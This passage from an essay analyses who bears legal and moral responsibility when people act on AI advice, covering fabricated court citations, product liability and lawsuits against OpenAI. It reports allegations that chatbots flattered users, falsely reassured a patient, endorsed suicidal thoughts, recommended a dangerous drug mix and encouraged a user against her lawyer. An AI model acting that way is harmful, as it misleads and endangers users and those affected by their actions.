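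A doctor who follows unusual AI advice takes a legal risk, whereas one who ignores it and gives ordinary care usually does not. This gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients may lose out if the unusual advice is better than accepted practice. The incentive could reverse once competent doctors routinely consult a particular program, because failing to consult it, or overruling it without a reason, could then fall below the standard of care.

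The standard also determines how much a doctor must check. A family doctor does not normally have to reread a scan that a radiologist has interpreted. She can rely on the radiologist's training and licence, and the radiologist is answerable for mistakes. A general-purpose chatbot comes with none of these assurances, so relying on it in the same way is harder to defend. Relying on a program that researchers have tested on similar patients, with a known error rate, is somewhere in between.

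In the Lahore trial, even physicians trained in AI's weaknesses did worse when its advice contained planted errors, which complicates the comparison with a "reasonably competent" doctor. If competent doctors often miss a certain kind of AI error even in good conditions, a defendant could argue that missing it was not negligent. A patient could reply that the profession should not set its standard by a common mistake. Mock-juror studies have tested how ordinary people might judge such doctors, and those judgments can differ from what the legal standard implies.

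### Should the person who acted bear all the responsibility?

One could argue that the human should always bear full responsibility if she could have checked the recommendation, because nothing would have happened unless she acted, and she could have found the mistake.

The argument works well for invented citations. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, so a two-minute lookup costs $10. The opponents' fees in *Couvrette* came to about $6,300 for each invented case. At that loss, the lookup is worthwhile if at least one citation in 630 is fake. *Couvrette* was an extreme case, but if the loss were a tenth as large, the lookup would still be worthwhile at one fake in 63.

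Now suppose an AI writes a litigation strategy that would take ten hours to rework, so that checking it this way costs $3,000. If a mistake would again lose $6,300, the check is worthwhile only if nearly half of such strategies are wrong. Checking was possible in both examples, but a reasonable person would routinely do it only in the first. If the mistake could kill someone, though, ten hours of work may be well worth it.

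Skipping an easy check does not by itself make a person fully responsible for the harm, because others may also have been able to prevent it. Castel held Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm jointly liable for one brief, and Clarke divided the fees in *Couvrette* between two lawyers. Likewise, a lawyer's failure to look up a case may reduce the chatbot company's share of the blame without eliminating it, because her carelessness does not show that the company was careful.

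Penalties on the person who acted can also have consequences for others. The rules barred Clarke from fining the *Couvrette* plaintiffs for their lawyers' legal arguments, but the plaintiffs still lost their claims. That loss is easier to defend than it would be for a client who knew nothing about the citations, because Clarke held the lead plaintiff partly responsible.

**Checking may take more time than the AI saves.** This is often true for strategies and diagnoses, and may be for a brief with a hundred citations. The courts reply that a lawyer has always had to verify what she files, with or without AI. If checking takes away the time savings, she can research the case another way. If she files without checking, she saves time but her mistakes harm other people. As Castel pointed out, the opposing party spends money exposing fake cases, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments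 that real precedents would have supported.

Rule 11, however, requires a reasonable inquiry, not certainty, and under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. In *Gharavi v. Google*, which is listed in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited a non-existent case that had appeared in Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The court denied sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest. Relying on a reputable source can therefore count in a lawyer's favour, although UNC Law Library cites research in which leading AI legal research tools produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

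**People without lawyers may be unable to check.** Rule 11 applies to them too. They can look up for free whether a case exists, but they may not understand whether it supports their argument. Many turned to AI because they could not get a lawyer. Courts seem to relax the penalty for them more than the duty. Of 50 decisions in Charlotin's database from 9 to 23 January 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves, and 16 of those ended with only a warning. Courts gave warnings in 5 of the 22 cases involving lawyers. But one self-represented plaintiff faced a recommendation to dismiss her case permanently.

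A warning also doesn't help an opponent who has already paid a lawyer to answer invented cases. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over filings that a self-represented opponent prepared with ChatGPT.

**Penalties have not secured compliance with the duty.** The number of decisions supported this objection for more than two years after *Mata*. Charlotin had recorded about 712 by the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn observed that the problem had persisted despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses.

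The numbers then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, lawyers are citing fewer fake cases mainly because chatbots invent fewer, and they may be checking no more carefully than before. Penalties also became harsher during this period and may have helped, but the counts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

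That would leave the errors that take more work to find. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that later courts had set aside. Looking up the citations in such a brief would confirm that every case was real but miss these errors. A lawyer who has looked up hundreds of citations without finding a fake also has less reason to suspect the next brief.

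Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer filed a brief that cited real cases but contained invented quotations. When he learned of the mistake, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court made him pay $2,500.

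In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require people filing documents to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately. Software can do most of the first check, but someone still has to read the cases to do the second.

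## When the maker of the AI is liable for what a user did

When someone acts on an AI's bad advice, the developer has a simple defence against paying for the harm:

1. Advice harms nobody until someone acts on it.
2. The user was free not to act.
3. A free act by another person breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm.
4. So the developer did not cause the harm.

The first premise is true of most Type 2 planning, though not of advice to do nothing. The second is true whenever the user had formal control. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on the third.

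### When a free act breaks the chain

Suppose a hiker asks a park ranger whether a footbridge is safe. The ranger has never inspected it but says yes, and the bridge collapses under the hiker. The hiker's free choice to cross is not enough to excuse the ranger. Advice of this kind does harm only when someone follows it, so if that choice were an excuse, nobody could be liable for careless advice. Courts have long made accountants, surveyors and other advisers compensate people who relied on their careless advice.

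A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person intends the harm. The hiker acted freely and deliberately, but he had false information and did not intend to fall. American courts often reach the same result by asking why the defendant's conduct was careless. The ranger's answer was careless because the hiker might cross, so the crossing does not excuse the ranger.

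The developer's defence can still succeed if the user knew the advice was probably wrong or used it in a way nobody could have expected. It also succeeds if the user would have done the same thing without the advice. Even if the defence fails, the claimant usually has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied the law of reliance to a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

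Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

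The decision does not bind other courts. It also concerned a company that used a chatbot to answer questions about its own fares and could have checked the answers against its own policy. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no list of correct answers to most of the questions people ask.

### Negligent misrepresentation and an invented case

Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. In American law, the usual starting point for such claims is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court decisions. According to Yao, it requires false information supplied in the course of business to guide another person, a failure to take reasonable care, justifiable reliance and a resulting loss.

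Yao imagines two versions of the chatbot that invents a precedent. The first conceals its uncertainty by presenting the citation as something it retrieved, and it neither gives a source nor prompts the lawyer to verify the citation. The second labels the citation as unverified generated text and tells the lawyer to look it up in a legal database, but she does not look it up.

| Element | Concealed uncertainty | Disclosed uncertainty |
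|---|---|---|
| False information | The case does not exist | The case does not exist, but the label warned that this was possible |
| Supplied in business for guidance | Likely, especially if the developer sells the product to lawyers | Likely, for the same reason |
| Lack of reasonable care | Easier to prove, because the developer presented generated text as a retrieved source | Harder to prove, because the developer disclosed the weakness and explained how to check |
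| Justifiable reliance | Doubtful, because a free search would have exposed the mistake | Very unlikely |
| Loss | A fine, legal fees or a lost client | The same |
| Yao's conclusion | The developer may be liable | The lawyer is primarily at fault |

Yao's conclusion about concealed uncertainty is weakest on reliance. Yao argues that reliance is more understandable when the system hides the signals that would have prompted the user to check. But the *Restatement* bars recovery by someone who relied on the information negligently, and a lawyer can look up a citation in two minutes.

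Many courts now divide the loss instead. Suppose the lawyer loses $10,000 and a jury assigns her 70% of the fault. In some states she could recover $3,000 from the developer, but in many others she would get nothing because she was more than half to blame.

A user can more easily justify relying on a litigation strategy that takes ten hours to check, but a strategy can be bad without containing a false statement of fact. The doctrine fits best when the AI gives a definite fact that is hard to verify, such as a total it extracted from 4,000 invoices.

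Section 552 also covers only financial loss. Section 311 of the same *Restatement* covers bodily injury caused by careless false information, and it does not require a business transaction. Yao discusses diagnostic recommendations under negligent misrepresentation but cites only section 552. An injured patient would need section 311.

Both rules apply only when someone relied on the information. An opponent who spends thousands of dollars proving that a lawyer cited a fake case has lost money but never believed the citation, so they would need a different legal claim.

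### Epistemic metadata

To make "reasonable care" more specific, Yao would require developers to provide epistemic metadata, including sources, confidence estimates, and warnings about subjects that the training data covers poorly. For the lawyer, this could mean a label that distinguishes retrieved cases from generated text, a link to each opinion, and a note that the training data contains few decisions on the Montreal Convention.

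One advantage is that a court can inspect an interface more easily than a neural network. Yao argues that judges and juries lack the expertise to evaluate whether an AI's outputs are reasonable but can check whether a developer included particular features.

However, a feature can be present and still mislead. A displayed confidence of 95% is also false information if that type of answer is right only 60% of the time. To discover this, a court would need the system's error rates and probably an expert to explain them, which removes much of the advantage.

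A developer might also put the same warning on everything. If one citation in 20 is fake and all 20 carry the warning, the lawyer knows she should check them but not which one to suspect. She would learn much more if the fake citation were the only one without a link. A court should therefore give less weight to a general disclaimer than to information about the particular answer. Users may not act on even accurate warnings. The experiments with physicians are encouraging on this point but not conclusive.

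### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Yao's comparison with prescription drugs comes from the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor.

The Texas Supreme Court applied the rule in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Patricia Hamilton took Centocor's drug Remicade for Crohn's disease and developed a condition resembling lupus. During her treatment, she had watched a company video for patients that did not mention this risk. The court still declined to make an exception for marketing aimed at patients. Her doctors already knew of the risk and had chosen the drug anyway, so a better warning to them would probably not have changed their decision.

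Yao considers the rule a reason not to hold AI developers automatically liable when professionals use their systems. But the rule does not protect a developer that supplies false information without adequate epistemic metadata.

The comparison works less well when the professional has little effective control. A doctor who prescribes a drug has usually examined the patient, but a reviewer who spends a second on each claim may receive a warning without acting on it. Drug warnings also describe known side effects, while a doctor using AI needs to know whether a particular diagnosis is wrong. If courts asked only whether the developer had sent a warning, a developer could escape liability by selling to hospitals where nobody had time to read it.

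People who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home have no intermediary, so the rule should not protect the developer. They are more like customers who buy a drug from the manufacturer without seeing a doctor.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It seeks $10.3 million, according to the Stanford Law School article *Designed to Cross* (2026), which argues that the case should be about product liability.

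In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges the following. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later, she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement, and he replied that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

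The judge denied that motion in February 2025, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to reopen the lawsuit. Dela Torre then added Nippon to another lawsuit. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts without proof. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* with a page reference that led to unrelated employment law cases.

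Nippon's three claims are that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, assisted an abuse of the courts and practised law without a licence. Nippon did not rely on ChatGPT's advice, and it does not sue for negligent misrepresentation.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's filing on Dela Torre: "Whether she made appropriate arguments is a question of her actions". OpenAI added that she was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her case was responsible for assessing her arguments.

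OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that traditional product liability law makes a company responsible for its tool (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon says that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. The case was still pending in October 2026.

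Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a tool such as a calculator can be useful without understanding anything. But the more OpenAI emphasises ChatGPT's help with court papers, the harder it becomes for the company to argue that it could not foresee people filing them.

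OpenAI's causal argument is stronger here than it would be if the user had believed an invented fact. Dela Torre wanted to challenge the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, and her lawyer had told her why she could not, so she might have filed something anyway. Nippon can answer that without ChatGPT she would have filed far fewer papers, or none that required an expensive response.

Nippon's account of the user's motives makes its case against OpenAI harder. To prove abuse of process, Nippon has to show that someone used the courts for an improper purpose, and it alleges that she acted out of anger and a wish for revenge. The stronger its proof of this, the more her filings look like her own project, with ChatGPT as the means. Nippon would then need evidence that OpenAI knowingly assisted her, and automated monitoring does not show that anyone at the company understood her conversations.

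Kalish notes that Nippon based its licensing claim on an Illinois law originally written for unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 law specifically prohibits corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

Stanford Law School's article proposes a different basis for liability. A court would ask whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, without having to decide whether software can practise law. The article argues that this standard would apply to every user, while liability for individual answers would invite a lawsuit over every conversation.

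Such a design might have prevented the motion, but perhaps not the reply that led Dela Torre to dismiss her lawyers. According to Nippon, ChatGPT said that the lawyer had dismissed her perspective and was trying to manipulate her emotionally, which is more a judgement about his tone than a legal conclusion. The refusal would also deny some accurate help to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), Illinois courts have also generally refused to award damages for purely financial losses, such as Nippon's legal fees, in product liability cases. One exception covers negligent misrepresentation by businesses that supply information, but it requires the plaintiff to have relied on the information, which Nippon did not do.

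### Medical advice followed at home

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, he alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms and that it played down the danger. It allegedly called tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous". He says it also praised him in religious terms for staying at home and urged him to remain in his recliner.

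On 13 July 2025, Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. According to the suit, doctors found clots in both lungs and said his immobility had probably made the embolism worse. Quartz (2026) reports that he brings eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection laws, and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authorisation.

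If the allegations are true, the free-act defence fits this case badly. Like the man with chest pain who stays at home, Winters followed the advice by not acting. He believed staying put was safe, so his choice was not informed either.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, and that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. The second point is a better argument than the free-act defence because it concerns the facts of the case. Winters may have had other reasons to avoid hospital, and his lawyers will have to show that different answers would have led him to seek care in time.

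In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and invited people to upload their medical records to it. The invitation may suggest that OpenAI expects people to rely on the service's answers, but it cannot explain what Winters believed six months before the launch.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who had died of an overdose a year earlier, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day he died ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that they also allege it told him the combination was safe. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version he used is no longer available.

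Nelson chose to take the drugs, but his parents describe his death as accidental. Like the hiker, he may have intended the act but not the harm. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, states that alcohol contributed to his death along with kratom and Xanax, but it does not allege that ChatGPT recommended alcohol. OpenAI could argue that he departed from the advice, and his parents could reply that ChatGPT should have asked what else he had taken or warned him about alcohol.

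A third family sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the family can prove this and that she followed the schedule, her actions would be closely connected to the advice, because a dosing schedule specifies what to take and when.

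None of these allegations has been through a trial, but in all three cases people apparently followed advice because they thought it was safe.

### When the user intended the harm

Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over users who deliberately hurt themselves or someone else. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

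A gunman's intentional killing comes much closer to what Hart and Honoré call a free, deliberate and informed act. Any information he received may also have been accurate, in which case the law of misrepresentation would not apply. The plaintiff has to argue instead that OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented the danger, or that its product strengthened his intention to kill.

Suicide is harder to classify. Courts have traditionally treated it as a free act that breaks the chain of causation, but they make exceptions, such as when the defendant was responsible for the person's care or caused the mental state that led to the death. Families suing OpenAI often argue something like the second exception. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February. The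 plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot helped create a person's intention to die, that intention is weaker evidence of an independent choice.

Courts have not yet settled whether an AI's maker is liable for what a user did. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted a related state case would resolve every issue. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

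### When advice counts as a product

Many of these plaintiffs also claim strict product liability, which requires proof that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In *Raine*, a suicide case, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Another common test for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In practice, that can be close to testing whether the designers took reasonable care.

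This route also weakens the free-act defence, because customers are supposed to use products. Ordinary use does not excuse a defect, though a manufacturer can blame a user for misuse it could not have foreseen, and in many states the user's own carelessness reduces the award.

All of this matters only if a court accepts that what caused the harm was a product. Two lines of American cases on published information reach different conclusions on that question.

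In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court considered a pilots' chart for approaching Las Vegas airport. An airliner had crashed, killing everyone on board. The words and numbers on the chart were correct, but its two diagrams used very different scales. The court treated the chart as a defective product because pilots bought it for a picture they could understand at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld strict liability for a chart whose publisher had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure.

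*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the same court, involved two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The court ruled that the ideas and expression in the book were not a product, partly because strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

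When a chatbot identifies a mushroom from a photograph as edible, the user is treating it as an instrument, like a compass, but when it writes three paragraphs about how to tell mushrooms apart, its answer is more like the encyclopedia. The court in *Winter* mentioned that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. That helps a plaintiff if the chatbot was sold for a specific purpose. If it was sold for general use, the two sides could disagree about what result it was designed to produce.

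Putnam also published a book that other people had written, whereas an AI company builds and trains the system that generates the advice. The rule that a publisher has no duty to investigate therefore fits an AI company poorly, although this difference does not make an explanation a product.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a companion chatbot and a teenager's suicide. She allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas or expression within it. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, but harder to apply to Winters' case, because the alleged defect was a tendency to give false reassurance, and he encountered it only through what the chatbot wrote.

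Yao explains that under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Because the law addresses only that argument, it matters more for an agent that makes a payment by itself than for Type 2 planning, where the developer argues that the human acted autonomously.

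The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and AI systems, even when people use them over the internet. But its introductory text says that information is not a product.

In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old law, the CJEU held that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column recommended applying grated horseradish to aching joints for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction.

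If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue under the new directive that the answer is information, like the newspaper column. The reader could reply that the software's function is to generate answers, so a dangerous answer means the software itself is unsafe. The reader has the better argument when the developer promotes the software for health advice, because the software is then meant to provide safe answers.

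Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help Nippon, which is a company, or a lawyer who has to pay a fine. An injured user's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation, but a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. For example, if a doctor followed a defective program's advice, her mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the patient.

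### What a log can prove

Yao treats the interaction log as the main evidence in all these disputes. How useful it is depends on what the court needs to find out.

| Question | Would a complete log answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the AI recommend? | Yes |
| Did the user see a warning? | Only that the screen displayed one, if the log records more than the text |
| Did the user check the advice elsewhere? | Rarely, unless they mentioned it |
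| Why did the user act? | No, although the user's messages may contain clues |

Nippon Life's complaint shows what kind of evidence a plaintiff might use without a log. To show that ChatGPT wrote Dela Torre's filings, Nippon Life compares their phrasing and layout with the chatbot's usual style, including an icon of the scales of justice. Someone also asked ChatGPT whether it knew *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that doesn't exist, and it summarized the case. This is suggestive, but a chatbot may invent details about a case because the question assumes that it exists. The original conversation would be much better evidence.

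OpenAI and Dela Torre may each have a record of that conversation, but Nippon was not part of it. Courts can order a developer to hand over records. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge in a case about an alleged stalker gave OpenAI about a week to provide a user's chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

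Some chatbot logs may be protected from disclosure in court. Stanford Law School describes two rulings from 10 February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that a defendant's documents from the consumer version of the chatbot Claude had no such protection. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan protected litigation materials that a woman representing herself had prepared with ChatGPT. If other courts follow the Michigan ruling, opponents may find it hardest to obtain the logs of people who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer.

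The developer usually controls the log, so Yao proposes two remedies for when it is missing or incomplete. The court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing record would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it. The court may also shift the burden of proof, so that the developer might have to prove that it displayed a warning, instead of the user having to prove that it did not.

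Both remedies go further than current American practice in some cases. In federal courts, a judge can generally tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. A company that never created a detailed log, or routinely deleted it before anyone expected a lawsuit, would usually avoid this presumption. Yao tries to address this by treating inadequate logging itself as evidence of a design defect. The EU's new directive is closer to Yao's proposal, because a court must presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

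These remedies are fair for facts that a proper log would have contained. If OpenAI had failed to keep Winters' conversations, it would be reasonable to make the company prove what ChatGPT had told him about his groin pain. But even a complete log would not show why he stayed in his recliner, so a court that also presumed that he relied on what ChatGPT said would be penalising the company for losing evidence it could never have recorded.

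Some American courts presume that a person would have followed an adequate warning unless the evidence suggests otherwise, so the claimant does not have to prove it. This presumption may be too generous when the user ignored similar warnings earlier in the conversation, and a log of that conversation could help the developer rebut it.

Courts can also look for evidence of reliance outside the log. In *Moffatt*, a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and Air Canada had admitted that the words were misleading, but the tribunal still had to decide whether they had affected the purchase. Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares before booking and had persistently pursued the refund afterwards, so the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

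## Who is blamed when the advice came from a machine

A tribunal can decide that someone relied on a machine's advice without deciding who deserves the blame. Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends a drug, a nurse gives it to a patient, and it reacts dangerously with another drug he takes. The nurse is causally responsible because she gave him the drug, but so are the people who built the chatbot and the managers who bought it.

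Whether she is morally responsible, meaning that she deserves blame, depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. If the patient's record left out the other drug, she may have caused the harm without deserving blame. Legal responsibility means that a court can make someone pay or impose a penalty. People can be legally responsible even if they did nothing wrong, as when a hospital has to compensate a patient for an employee's carelessness. A nurse who wrongly skips a check may face no legal responsibility if the patient turns out to be fine.

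### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who fairly deserves the blame. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator meets this condition because the manual explains what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
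3. A machine that learns changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to deserve the blame.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this delay. But a manufacturer can know that its lifts will sometimes strand people without knowing whom or when, and it can still deserve blame for taking that risk. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

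The responsibility gap concerns machines that act without human intervention, but in Type 2 planning a human always intervenes. Matthias considers this arrangement in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which Matthias calls the "trivial solution". He rejects it because the program was meant for places without an expert and would be unnecessary where one was available. Hospitals have since found reasons to use such programs alongside experts, but this closes the gap only if the expert can really verify the diagnosis.

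*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite worry, that a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors rather than the designers' or managers'.

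The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a less clear case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. But two of them had little practice flying by hand after years of automated flying, and Airbus had begun replacing the faulty type of sensor but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

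A moral crumple zone therefore needs a person who appears to be in charge but has limited control, and other people with more control whom the public overlooks. According to Elish, it usually forms soon after a highly publicised accident. The case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, was an exception. The machine's screen indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. By the time the press reported the accidents, almost two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

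The moral crumple zone fits Type 2 planning better than the responsibility gap does, because a human always takes the last step and is easy to identify. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a case in which a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and people blame the nurse for not catching the mistake. Whether this is unfair depends on how much effective control she had. A nurse with thirty seconds to decide and no access to the patient's record would be in a crumple zone, but the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were not, because they could have looked up the cases they cited.

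The two worries are also compatible, because Matthias is concerned with who deserves blame and Elish with who receives it. A gap can lead to a crumple zone. If nobody deserves the blame for a death, the family, the newspapers and the hospital may still look for someone to hold responsible, and the nurse is the closest person.

### When an AI instructs and a human acts

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people divide blame between a human and an AI. UK and US participants read about the hacking of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated the causal role and the blame of each party on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

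In Study 2, a man called Henry Brown gave an AI an instruction and the AI hacked a bank, as in Type 1 planning. In Study 3, which had 160 participants, the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. In one version, the AI named both the goal and the means, telling Henry to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the other, it told him only to make money quickly, and the hacking was his own idea.

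| Who did what | What the instruction named | Causality: human / AI | Blame: human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry instructed, the AI acted | Goal and means | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 |
| Henry instructed, the AI acted | Goal only | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 |
| The AI instructed, Henry acted | Goal and means | 83 / 57 | 87 / 57 |
| The AI instructed, Henry acted | Goal only | 92 / 25 | 94 / 25 |

The third row is the closest to Type 2 planning, because the AI supplied the plan and Henry carried it out. Participants blamed the AI more than twice as much as in the fourth row (57 versus 25), but they blamed Henry only slightly less (87 versus 94). Part of the AI's increase may come from the wording, since the story called the AI "rogue" only in the version where the AI named the means.

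Henry also received about the same blame for carrying out a full plan as for ordering one. When the instruction named only the goal, a human instructor received twice as much blame as an AI giving the same instruction. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this reflects perceived autonomy. A human can depart from an instruction, so participants may assume that someone who follows it shares its purpose. If so, people blame the executor partly because he has the right to refuse.

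We can infer much less from these ratings about a doctor who follows a mistaken diagnosis. Henry knew he was robbing a bank, and no further information would have changed what he was doing, but the doctor believes she is helping her patient and would act differently if she knew the diagnosis was wrong. A fairer comparison would be a story in which the AI told Henry that the bank had hired him to test its security.

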